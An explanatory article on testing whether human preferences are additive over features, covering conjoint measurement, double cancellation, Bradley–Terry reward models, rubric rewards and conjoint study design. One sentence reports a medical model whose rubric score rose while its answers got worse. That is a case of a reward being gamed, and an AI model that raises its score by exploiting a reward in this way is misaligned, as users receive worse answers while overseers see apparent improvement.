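# Testing whether human values add up over the features AI systems use

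## What it means for values to add up, and where AI systems assume it

In economics and decision theory, an additive value function is a rule that values an option by assigning a number to each of its properties and adding the numbers. Someone follows such a rule if they value a flat by adding separate amounts for its size, location and balcony, with each amount unaffected by the flat's other properties. The rule fails when the value of one property depends on another. For example, a balcony may add a lot of value to a flat on a quiet street but none to a flat above a motorway.

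Many AI systems score outcomes additively. Their designers list the properties a good outcome should have (an answer should be accurate, polite, and safe), score each one, and add the scores. Experiments can test whether people's own evaluations are also additive. This matters because a system trained on a sum is fitted to that sum, even in cases where people would judge differently.

A *feature* is a described property of an option, such as the accuracy of a response, and the forms it can take (accurate, inaccurate) are its *levels*. A *profile* is one option described by a level of every feature. An *additive value function* assigns each profile a value equal to the sum of one term per feature, where each term depends only on that feature's level. The amount that a level contributes to the sum is its *part-worth*.

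### An example with two features

Suppose a person values four possible answers to a question like this:

| | Plain | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccurate** | 0 | −1 |
| **Accurate** | 2 | 3 |

Friendliness improves an accurate answer by one point but makes an inaccurate answer one point worse, perhaps because a friendly tone makes the mistake more believable. A single part-worth for friendliness can't be both +1 and −1, so no sum of an accuracy term and a friendliness term reproduces the table.

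The *interaction contrast* measures how far the values are from adding up. It is the effect of friendliness on accurate answers minus its effect on inaccurate ones, which here is 3 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = 2. The contrast is zero for any table whose values add up.

The *main effect* of a feature is the effect of changing it, averaged over the levels of the other features. In these numbers, accuracy adds 2 points to a plain answer and 4 to a friendly one, so its main effect is 3. Friendliness subtracts 1 point from an inaccurate answer and adds 1 to an accurate one, so its main effect is 0. The sum that fits best by least squares therefore gives −0.5 to both inaccurate answers and 2.5 to both accurate ones, so it is off by half a point for every answer. A researcher who looked only at main effects would wrongly report that this person does not care about tone.

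### A ladder of models

Several forms lie between a plain weighted sum and no restriction at all. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the levels of n features.

| Model | Formula for the value v | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | v = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | A fixed weight times each feature's numerical level |
| Additive | v = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) | Any part-worth for any level |
| Additive after rescaling | v = F(v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)), with F increasing | A bend in the overall scale |
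| Additive plus pairwise terms | v = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) + v₁₂(x₁, x₂) + … (one such term per pair) | The effect of a feature may change with any one other |
| Unrestricted | v = f(x₁, …, xₙ) | Anything |

Linear and additive models are equivalent for yes-or-no features but can differ for features with more than two levels. If people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, length has no fixed weight per word, as a linear model requires. But each length can still have a part-worth that stays the same regardless of the answer's other features, which is all an additive model requires.

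An interaction is *removable* if it comes only from the measuring scale, so that rescaling eliminates it. Another person might value the same four answers at 1 (inaccurate and plain), 2 (inaccurate and friendly), 3 (accurate and plain) and 6 (accurate and friendly). The contrast is again 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, but friendliness doubles the value in both rows, and taking logarithms turns that doubling into a constant addition. The interaction in the running example can't be removed this way, because friendliness helps in one row and hurts in the other. Inside F, friendliness has a single part-worth, either positive or negative, so no increasing F can produce both effects.

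What the running example needs is a pairwise term. Write a = 1 for an accurate answer and f = 1 for a friendly one, with 0 otherwise, and the table is v = 2a − f + 2af. With only two features, a pairwise term already allows any table whatever; the unrestricted model becomes a separate rung once there are three. (The ladder is also not quite a ladder. A rescaled sum of three features can have a three-way interaction on its original scale, which pairwise terms cannot express, while the running example has a pairwise interaction that no rescaling can remove.)

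Each relaxation requires more data. Six features with three levels each make 729 profiles. Counting a constant, a linear model of them has 7 numbers to estimate and an additive model has 13. Adding pairwise terms raises the count to 73, and the unrestricted model needs a separate number for each of the 729 profiles.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry rule

Chatbot developers rarely have a formula for a good answer, so they collect comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. They use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs as people would, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a language model whose word-predicting output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number.

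A statistical rule of 1952, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects the choices to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to be chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person in the running example chose by this rule, they would pick the friendly version of an accurate answer over the plain version 73 per cent of the time, but the friendly version of an inaccurate answer only 27 per cent of the time. They would pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 88 per cent of the time when both were plain and 98 per cent when both were friendly.

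The formula subtracts one option's total score from the other's, but it does not assume that each total is a sum over features, so r can come from any rung of the ladder. The rule does supply a scale. The log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) equal the difference in score, so choices can reveal an interaction contrast of 2. They can reveal removable interactions too. The person with values 1, 2, 3 and 6 would also show a contrast of 2 in log-odds, if those values were the scores that governed their choices.

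An older worry is whether there is a single score to break down into features. In *Lecture 8* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Lambert also notes that preferences drift and depend on framing. Additivity assumes that a single score exists, which Lambert doubts, and also that the score is a sum over features.

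### Where the sums enter

The assumption predates chatbots and appears in work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) allowed each state its own reward when there were few enough states to tabulate, which is the unrestricted rung. For very large or infinite sets of states, they approximated the reward by a linear function. In both cases, many different rewards fit the same behaviour (a constant reward always fits, because it makes every behaviour optimal), so Ng and Russell needed rules of thumb to choose among them.

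In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that an expert's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. In their driving example, the features might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The long-run value of any way of driving is then the same weighted sum, applied to the total amount of each feature it can expect to accumulate, with later amounts discounted. A learner that comes close to the expert's totals therefore comes close to the expert's performance, even if it never finds the weights. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the listed features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference, at any state, between the true reward and the weighted sum. Omitting an interaction, such as a preference for the middle lane only in light traffic, contributes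 to that error.

Most early work kept the linear form, as Levine, Popović and Koltun noted in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, which offered a flexible alternative. Shi and Knox (2026) still use the linear form in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, partly because their method of narrowing down the weights makes sense only for a linear reward. They fit the reward by asking people to compare invented outcomes.

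In language models the most visible sum is now the *rubric*, a list of criteria on which a judge, usually another language model, assesses a response one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the verdicts like this:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Consider a rubric with one essential, one important and one optional criterion. A response that meets only the essential criterion earns half the available reward. A response that fails the essential criterion and meets the other two earns exactly the same half.

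This is *compensation*, making up for a failure on one feature by scoring well on others, and a weighted sum allows it whatever the weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the normalised weighted sum as the standard choice, and gives compensation as the reason a medical model's rubric score rose while its answers got worse. A rubric of this kind also cannot represent the running example. Any positive weight on friendliness wrongly ranks the inaccurate friendly answer above the inaccurate plain one, and any negative weight wrongly ranks the accurate plain answer above the accurate friendly one.

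Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. That puts the aggregation on the top rung, since the judge may combine the criteria in any way, but no formula then shows how it combines them.

The weights in a rubric can misrepresent how much each criterion counts, even where a sum is the right form. When the judge returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and the gap between the judge's scores for good and bad responses. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call this gap the criterion's reward gain. For one judge model they measured an average gain of about 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had very unequal influence. Some developers convert each confidence score to a yes or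 no, or to a probability, before adding. The reward is then additive in the judge's scores but not linear in them, and a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

### Individual users as mixtures

A single reward model averages over people who disagree. One remedy gives each user a personal sum. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of user h as

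r_h = w_h1 φ₁ + … + w_hd φ_d.

The φs are *reward features*, functions of the prompt and response that a network learns from many people's comparisons and that all users share. Only the weights differ between users. For a new user, the features stay frozen and an ordinary logistic regression estimates the weights. About 30 ranked pairs were enough for this. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum inside the Bradley–Terry rule and chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. This method needs 10 to 20 answers. In a test with real people, they preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time.

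These results are good for personalisation but are weak evidence that anyone's values add up. Most of the tests by Barreto and colleagues used simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 computable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and preferred whichever response had the higher total, so they were linear by construction. Given ten examples from each of 500 unseen users, the model predicted their choices about 70 per cent of the time. Nonlinear rivals did poorly, but they had far more to learn from ten examples, and there was no nonlinearity to find. In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on human data stood in for users, and the method equalled or beat the alternatives in most cases. The 67 per cent figure comes from real people, but it compares a personalised system with an unpersonalised one. A personal model with interactions in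 it might have won as often, or more.

The weights are also harder to interpret than they look because, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, the split into features and weights is not unique. For example, one could replace accuracy and friendliness with their sum and difference, adjust every user's weights to match, and get the same rewards. So a learned reward feature need not correspond to anything a person would name.

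### Additive in which features?

If we add a third feature, c, to the running example, equal to 1 when an answer is both accurate and friendly, the table becomes a weighted sum, v = 2a − f + 2c. This changes the list of features but not the person's values. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have automated this step. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) build reward features by joining simpler ones with a logical "and", and Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do so specifically so that a linear function of the composite features can represent the reward.

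Additivity is trivial if the features can be chosen freely, because one of them could be the reward itself. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls its linear reward "not restrictive" for this reason. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) treats the same linear form as a real limitation, with an error that grows with the distance between the true reward and its best linear approximation. Both are right, because the earlier paper leaves the features free and the later one fixes them. The choice of features also mattered in the personalisation experiments. Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to features that a network had learned without distinguishing between users, and the resulting model, though still linear, predicted no better than one without personal weights because the features were the wrong ones.

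Neural reward models typically compute their score as a sum, because the last layer is linear: it multiplies each internal activation by a weight and adds the results. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to break a reward into parts, since any way of writing the activations as a sum also gives a way of writing the score as a sum. Zhang and colleagues build the breakdown into the model by inserting a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations through a large dictionary of features, of which only about 0.3 per cent may be active at once. The reward is then a weighted sum over the active features. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

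These models are therefore additive, and even linear, in their own internal features, whatever the people who supplied the comparisons are like, so a sum in the last layer is no evidence about human values. For example, an internal feature may be active only when an answer is both accurate and friendly. The score would then add up over internal features but still have an interaction contrast of 2 in accuracy and friendliness.

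Whether values add up is a meaningful question only for a fixed list of features, and some lists are unsuitable for asking it. A feature that already contains the verdict, such as "good overall", settles the question by definition. Adding "accurate and friendly" to a list that already has "accurate" and "friendly" causes a different problem, because nobody can vary it independently of the other two. Three yes-or-no features should give eight combinations, but here only four are possible because the first two features determine the third. With only "accurate" and "friendly" on the list, a writer can produce all four combinations and a person can judge each one. The values in the running example do not add up over those two features.

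## The conditions a ranking must meet to come from a sum

A person may know which of two answers is better without knowing by how much, and so can supply only a ranking. Many sets of numbers describe the same ranking, because any increasing transformation of a value function leaves the options in the same order, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple-criteria decision making). A ranking can therefore be used to test whether any part-worths have totals that put the profiles in the right order, which is the "additive after rescaling" rung of the ladder, but not whether the person's values add up on one particular scale.

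*Additive conjoint measurement* is the theory of which rankings can come from a sum. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently published another in 1964. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, gives the full technical treatment. The theory settled an old dispute for psychologists. A British scientific committee had concluded in 1940 that nobody could measure psychological attributes as physicists measure length, because nobody can lay two sensations end to end like rods. Luce and Tukey proved that a ranking of combinations can be enough for such measurement.

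### Preferential independence

A group of features is *preferentially independent* of the others if the ranking of profiles that differ only in that group stays the same whatever fixed levels the other features have. Every sum has this property. Take two profiles that share the level z on a third feature:

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(z) > v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + v₃(z).

The term v₃(z) is on both sides and cancels, so changing z cannot change which profile wins.

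The friendliness example from the previous section violates independence, because the person prefers the friendly version of an accurate answer but the plain version of an inaccurate one. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They also report that specialists in multiple-criteria decisions accept independence almost universally, and that many blame its failures on a badly chosen list of attributes. If someone prefers steak tomorrow after pizza today, but pizza tomorrow after steak today, those specialists would add "variety" to the list. This has the same drawback as adding "accurate and friendly" as a third feature, because nobody can change the variety without changing a meal.

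A ranking can pass a check on each feature separately and still not come from a sum. Suppose the value of an answer is the number of points it covers times the fraction of them that are correct, plus 1.5 if the formatting is tidy. Improving any one feature always helps. If 90 per cent of the points are correct, an untidy answer covering four points beats a tidy one covering two, by 3.6 to 3.3, but if only half are correct, the tidy answer wins by 2.5 to 2. The trade-off between coverage and formatting depends on accuracy, so no sum of separate feature scores can produce this ranking. Additivity requires *mutual preferential independence*, which means that for every group of features, the ranking of answers that differ only in that group does not depend on the values of the other features.

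Valuing an answer by its worst feature also breaks independence, though less visibly. Suppose a person scores accuracy and safety from 1 to 9 and values an answer at the lower of the two scores. Raising accuracy from 2 to 5 raises the value from 2 to 5 if safety is 9, but leaves it at 1 if safety is 1. A sum can't reproduce this, because the part-worth of accuracy 5 would have to be both greater than that of accuracy 2 and equal to it.

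This rule turns preferences into ties but never reverses them. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this weaker property weak separability. If the person breaks the ties by comparing the better scores, the ranking does come from a sum. With three levels on each feature, part-worths of −9, −3 and −1 for levels 1, 2 and 3 produce this ranking. For example, an answer scoring 1 and 3 totals −10 and loses to one scoring 2 and 2, which totals −6. A ranking can therefore be additive even though no score on the better feature makes up for a lower score on the worse one.

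### Double cancellation

With two levels of each of two features, independence is all that a sum requires of a ranking. Larger tables can satisfy it and still fail. Here a person has ranked nine answers from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Brief | Moderate detail | Full detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low accuracy** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Medium accuracy** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **High accuracy** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column. More detail is always better, and so is more accuracy, so independence holds. But suppose the ranking came from part-worths a₁, a₂, a₃ for accuracy and d₁, d₂, d₃ for detail. The answer ranked 3 beats the answer ranked 2, and 8 beats 7:

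a₁ + d₂ > a₂ + d₁

a₂ + d₃ > a₃ + d₂

Add the two inequalities. Both a₂ and d₂ now stand on each side, and removing them leaves

a₁ + d₃ > a₃ + d₁.

A full answer of low accuracy should therefore beat a brief answer of high accuracy, but in the table it loses, 4 to 5. The requirement that the third preference follow from the other two is called *double cancellation* because two terms drop out.

The person's choices imply that going from brief to moderate detail is worth more than going from low to medium accuracy, and that going from moderate to full detail is worth more than going from medium to high accuracy. If each step had a fixed value, going from brief to full detail would be worth more than going from low to high accuracy, but the last comparison implies the reverse. An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change any of the three comparisons, so no rescaling can make this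 table additive.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made the same point in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978) with two three-by-three tables of made-up recall probabilities. The tables differ in one cell, which is 0.40 in one and 0.55 in the other. Both satisfy independence. The table with 0.40 also satisfies double cancellation, and adding part-worths of 0, 4 and 6 for one factor to part-worths of 0, 2 and 3 for the other reproduces its order exactly. The table with 0.55 violates double cancellation, so no order-preserving change of scale can remove its interaction.

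Passing the double cancellation test on a three-by-three table is weak evidence. There are 42 ways to rank the nine cells without ties so that the ranks rise along every row and column, and only six of them violate double cancellation. A person who satisfied independence but otherwise ranked at random would pass six times in seven. More levels make the test harder to pass by luck. Loftus counts a separate test for each choice of three levels from one feature and three from the other, so two features with five levels each give 100 tests.

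### Building a scale out of trade-offs

The conditions so far can only show that a ranking does not come from a sum. The proof that part-worths exist works by constructing them, with a step on one feature as the standard for measuring steps on another, much as one measures a rod by counting how many copies of a standard length match it.

Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this with a consultant choosing an office. The consultant regards a 20-minute commute with 70 per cent of clients nearby as exactly as good as a 25-minute commute with 78 per cent nearby. A rise from 78 to 88 per cent would also exactly offset the same five minutes. If the values add up, the steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 88 must therefore be worth the same. Repeating the question from 88 gives the next level, and so on, producing a *standard sequence* of levels equally spaced in value. One can then use any step in it to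 mark off equally spaced commuting times.

Two such sequences make a grid. Let (2, 1) be the profile two steps up on the first feature and one step up on the second. The construction guarantees that (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), and that (2, 0) and (0, 2) both tie with (1, 1). If values add up, (2, 1) must also tie with (1, 2), since both are three steps up. With only two features, neither the construction nor independence guarantees this tie, so it has to be a separate assumption. This is the *Thomsen condition*, which is double cancellation with ties in place of preferences. It is named after G. Thomsen, who first proved a theorem about when three families of curves in a plane can become three families of parallel straight lines. Debreu relied on this theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). For two features, the families are the lines of constant level on each feature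 and the curves joining equally good profiles.

The construction needs two further assumptions. *Restricted solvability* means that if a profile ranks between two others that differ in only one feature, some level of that feature gives an exact tie with it. This can hold even when no amount of money would make up for a difference in another feature. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a firm might hold that no profit would make investing in cocaine as good as investing in software. The *Archimedean condition* excludes levels that are infinitely many steps away by requiring every standard sequence between two fixed levels to be finite.

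Economists usually assume continuity instead of solvability. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) proves that the two are equivalent for a wide class of rankings over continuous features. A finite experiment can refute independence and double cancellation, but it cannot directly refute solvability or the Archimedean condition, because a researcher can always suppose that the missing level lies between those offered, or that the sequence ends further on.

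If solvability holds on both features and both matter to the person, a ranking comes from a sum exactly when it is complete, transitive and independent and satisfies the Thomsen and Archimedean conditions. The part-worths are then unique, except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each feature's part-worths. So it is meaningful to say that one step in accuracy is worth twice as much as some step in detail, but not that a level of accuracy is worth 5.

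The theory also gives no meaning to the "importance" of a feature by itself. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to set the weights of an additive model by asking which attribute is more important. A feature's weight depends on the range from its worst to its best level, and widening the range increases the weight. For example, "accuracy matters more than tone" could be true if accuracy ranges from a fabricated answer to a correct one, but false if the worst error is a misspelt name. The hand-set rubric weights in the previous section came from importance labels of this kind.

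### Why a third feature helps

With three or more features that matter, the Thomsen condition is no longer a separate assumption, because mutual preferential independence implies it. To see why, choose steps on three features that are worth the same, so that (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all tie, and let (2, 0, 0) tie with (1, 1, 0) as before.

A step on the second feature is worth a step on the third at every level of the first, so (1, 1, 0) ties with (1, 0, 1). So (2, 0, 0) also ties with (1, 0, 1). These two profiles both have level 0 on the second feature, and by independence they still tie when that level is raised to 1 in both, so (2, 1, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1). The same argument with the first two features exchanged shows that (1, 2, 0) ties with (1, 1, 1). Therefore (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) tie with each other. With only two features, the Thomsen condition was needed to get this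 tie.

Mutual preferential independence is therefore the condition to check in most real problems. A researcher tests whether the trade-off between two features changes when a third feature changes. Bouyssou and Pirlot add that researchers don't need to check every possible group of features when the features have a rich enough range of levels.

Features listed for AI responses often lack that range. "Contains a refusal", for example, has only two levels. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* gives an example with three features, only two of them solvable, where independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails. So a study with two graded features and one yes-or-no feature should still test double cancellation on the graded pair.

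### Interactions that depend on the scale

If a ranking meets the conditions, any interaction in the scores that produce it can be removed, as it was for the person in the previous section who valued four answers at 1, 2, 3 and 6. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, is one of many such cases in physics. Luce and Narens (1983) note that the logarithm of such a product, which is a sum, represents the order equally well.

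A change of scale can also create an interaction where there was none. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 kilometres an hour faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 kilometres an hour, but about 14 minutes if it is 60.

Ratings raise this problem because nobody knows how a rating relates to the value behind it. Suppose a person's values for the inaccurate plain, inaccurate friendly, accurate plain and accurate friendly answers are 1, 3, 5 and 7. These values are additive, since friendliness always adds 2 and accuracy always adds 4. But the person is sparing with top marks, so on a five-point scale they rate the answers 1, 3, 4.5 and 5. Friendliness then appears to be worth 2 points in an inaccurate answer and only half a point in an accurate one. This interaction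 comes entirely from how the person uses the scale.

Loftus studied the equivalent problem in memory experiments, where psychologists measure the probability of recall but want to know about the information in memory. Loftus drew four curves that might relate recall probability to information and applied them to one set of data. Two curves kept the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so the data could not show in which condition people forget faster. Only a *crossover* interaction, in which the ordering along one factor depends on the level of the other, remains under every increasing curve.

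In a two-by-two table, the interaction is removable if half the interaction contrast, ignoring its sign, is smaller than both main effects, because neither feature then ever changes direction. In the table with values 1, 2, 3 and 6, the main effects are 3 and 2 and half the contrast is 1, so the interaction is removable. In the friendliness example, the main effects are 3 and 0 and half the contrast is 1, so the interaction cannot be removed. *Buy three but get only two* relies on this arithmetic when its subtitle calls the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis "always uninterpretable". When the smallest effect is a main effect, that main effect should be distrusted. Friendliness has a main effect of exactly zero in the example, but stretching the top of the scale would make it positive and stretching the bottom would make it negative.

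Knowing something about the rating scale can show that an interaction is real even if it does not cross over. If ratings only flatten towards the top, gaps that widen towards the top cannot be an artefact, since the flattening would have narrowed them. Gaps that narrow towards the top could come from either the scale or the values. But many rating scales flatten at both ends, and Loftus found that with such S-shaped curves only crossovers can be safely interpreted. Two features can also have additive effects on ratings but interact in the values behind them.

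Wagenmakers and colleagues concluded that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of this problem 33 years after Loftus's article. They examined citations of the article, questioned students and faculty, and reviewed statistics textbooks and a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging*. Their rule that an interaction is removable unless it crosses over applies to two-by-two tables. The three-by-three table above has no crossover, but its interaction is not removable. The distinction between removable and non-removable interactions applies equally to hotel ratings and peer review scores.

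### Searching for part-worths

Real data are finite. Nobody ranks a continuum of profiles, exact ties are rare, and without ties the Thomsen condition has nothing to apply to. A more direct method is to search for the part-worths themselves. Each time a person prefers profile x to profile y, write down

v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ) + 1.

The part-worths are the unknowns. Replacing "greater than" with a margin of 1 doesn't change whether a solution exists, since multiplying all the part-worths by a large enough number turns any positive difference into a difference of at least 1. *Linear programming*, a standard technique for problems made of linear inequalities, then either finds part-worths that satisfy the whole list or proves that there are none.

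When there are none, a particular set of preferences is to blame. In the three-by-three table it is these:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy, moderate detail (3) | Medium accuracy, brief (2) |
| Medium accuracy, full detail (8) | High accuracy, moderate detail (7) |
| High accuracy, brief (5) | Low accuracy, full detail (4) |

Each column contains every level of accuracy once and every level of detail once. In an additive model the two columns must therefore have the same total. But each answer on the left beats the one beside it, so the left column must also have the larger total.

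Dana Scott proved in 1964 that if a complete ranking of a finite set does not come from a sum, there is always some list of comparisons in which both sides use the same levels equally often, but one side is never ranked lower and is ranked higher at least once. Two comparisons are enough to show a failure of independence, as in the friendliness example, and three are enough to show a failure of double cancellation. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that for any list length, some finite ranking passes every check up to that length and fails at the next. Linear programming can test a ranking without checking the lists one by one.

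Finding part-worths that fit a ranking establishes less than the grid construction does. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six profiles in which the middle level of a three-level feature can lie either a third or two-thirds of the way from the worst level to the best, with the other part-worths unchanged. Both values fit the ranking perfectly, so it would be wrong to report either as the person's value for that level.

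People also contradict themselves, so their answers can fail the test even when their values are additive. For example, a person with additive values might find the two options equally good in each of the three pairs in the table above. If they choose at random, all three choices will point the same way round a quarter of the time, and the program will classify their values as non-additive. Infeasibility therefore proves that the recorded answers do not come from a sum, but it does not prove that the person's values are non-additive.

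One response is to measure how much correction the answers need. A method called UTA (from the French for "additive utility") adjusts the total value of each profile up or down and minimises the total size of the adjustments. A minimum of zero means that some additive value function fits every answer. A larger minimum is hard to interpret because it depends on what is minimised, and minimising the largest adjustment would be just as reasonable. It also does not show how many answers would have to change. Finding that number requires solving a harder, integer version of the problem. Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest showing the person the conflicting answers and letting them reconsider. This is sensible when the aim is to help someone decide, but risky in a test of additivity, because a person under pressure to be consistent may revise their answers to fit a sum.

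When testing, it is better to ask the same question more than once and to model the errors with a rule such as Bradley–Terry. Statistical estimation of interactions can then be used to judge whether the violations are more than error would produce.

### When the choice is between gambles

A sum that ranks single outcomes correctly may still rank gambles wrongly. Someone who chooses by *expected utility* values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Taking logarithms of the utilities can change which gamble has the higher average. For gambles, only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so rescaling can no longer remove an interaction.

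The stricter condition that gambles require is *additive independence*: a person cares only about the chances of each feature's levels, and not about which levels occur together. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined it through indifference between special pairs of gambles, and proved that utility is then a sum of one term per feature. For two features the test uses a pair of 50–50 lotteries:

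- an even chance of an accurate, friendly answer or an inaccurate, plain one;
- an even chance of an accurate, plain answer or an inaccurate, friendly one.

Both lotteries give an even chance of accuracy and an even chance of friendliness. If utility is additive, a person must be indifferent between them. If the values in the friendliness example are utilities, the lotteries are worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The difference between the lotteries is always half the interaction contrast, and here it is 1. The person with values 1, 2, 3 and 6 also fails the test, because their lotteries are worth 3.5 and 2.5, even though their ranking of single answers comes from a sum.

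The condition matters for training chatbots because training raises the average reward over many responses. Suppose two chatbots are each right half the time, but one is friendly only when it is right and the other only when it is wrong. Any reward that adds a term for accuracy to a term for friendliness gives them the same average.

When additive independence fails, decision analysts often turn to a multiplicative form, which the standard textbook treatment by Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, made familiar:

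1 + ku(x) = (1 + kk₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ(xₙ)).

Here u and each uᵢ run from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best, and kᵢ is the utility of a profile with feature i at its best level and all others at their worst. The constant k makes the two sides equal when every feature is at its best. If the kᵢ add up to 1, k is zero and the formula reduces to a sum. A positive k means good levels are worth more together than apart, and a negative k means they partly substitute for each other.

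For example, the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so accuracy alone is worth 0.4 and friendliness alone 0.2. The constant is k = 5, because (1 + 5 × 0.4)(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3 × 2 = 6 = 1 + 5. The formula recovers the product that generated the table, but it needs one more number than a sum does. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that if a person's utilities have this form, two simple trade-off judgements are enough to reveal whether k is zero, however many features there are, without lotteries.

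The multiplicative form requires *mutual utility independence*, which means that a person's preferences among gambles on any group of features must not change when the fixed levels of the other features change. In the friendliness example, preferences change even among certain outcomes, so the multiplicative form fails there too.

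## Designing a conjoint study that can reveal interactions

In a *conjoint study*, people rate or choose between profiles whose features a researcher varies by design. The name comes from conjoint measurement, the theory of when a ranking comes from a sum, but most conjoint studies cannot test the theory's conditions. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, describe how practice moved away from the theory. The theory starts from a person's ranking of every combination of feature levels. People's rankings generally violate at least one of its axioms, and the theory has no account of error, so it gives no way to decide how many violations are too many. When market researchers adopted conjoint methods around 1970, they showed people only some of the combinations, replaced rankings with ratings and estimated part-worths with statistical models.

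Louviere and colleagues report that the vast majority of published applications used *main-effects plans*, which are selections of profiles that let a researcher estimate only main effects. The estimates from such a plan are right only if values add up, and the plan provides no data to check whether they do. Sawtooth Software's *Attribute Interactions*, a page from the manual of a commercial conjoint program, defends this practice because main effects tend to capture most of the variance in choices. Even if that is true, it is a poor reason to leave interactions out of a test of additivity. In the friendliness example, the best-fitting sum captures 90 per cent of the variance in the four values but still implies that tone makes no difference.

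### Features and levels

Researchers have no standard way of choosing features, but usually begin with interviews or focus groups. A test of additivity also requires every combination of levels to be possible. Suppose the features are "refuses the request" and "answers completely". No response does both, so the two-by-two table has an empty cell. The other three values can't test additivity, because a sum fits any three values exactly (one fixes the constant and the other two fix the effects). Replacing "refuses the request" with "adds a safety warning" makes all four combinations possible.

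Researchers often leave out odd combinations of features, such as a doctor without a college degree, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai note in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*. This makes the task more realistic, but each omission removes some of the comparisons that could show that values don't add up across features.

Two levels per feature are enough to reveal a reversal like the one in the friendliness example. Graded features such as length need at least three levels, because double cancellation can fail only in a table with at least three rows and three columns. The levels should also be far enough apart for people to notice any interaction.

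### Ratings or choices

When people rate each profile, the researcher can calculate the interaction contrast by subtracting ratings. But the rating scale itself can create or hide an interaction. Having people choose directly, for example between the friendly and plain versions of the same answer, avoids that problem because it involves no scale.

Another reason Louviere and colleagues prefer choices is that choices come with a theory of error. This is random utility theory, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. In it, an option's value to a person is a systematic part plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. One common assumption about the random part gives the Bradley–Terry rule for pairs.

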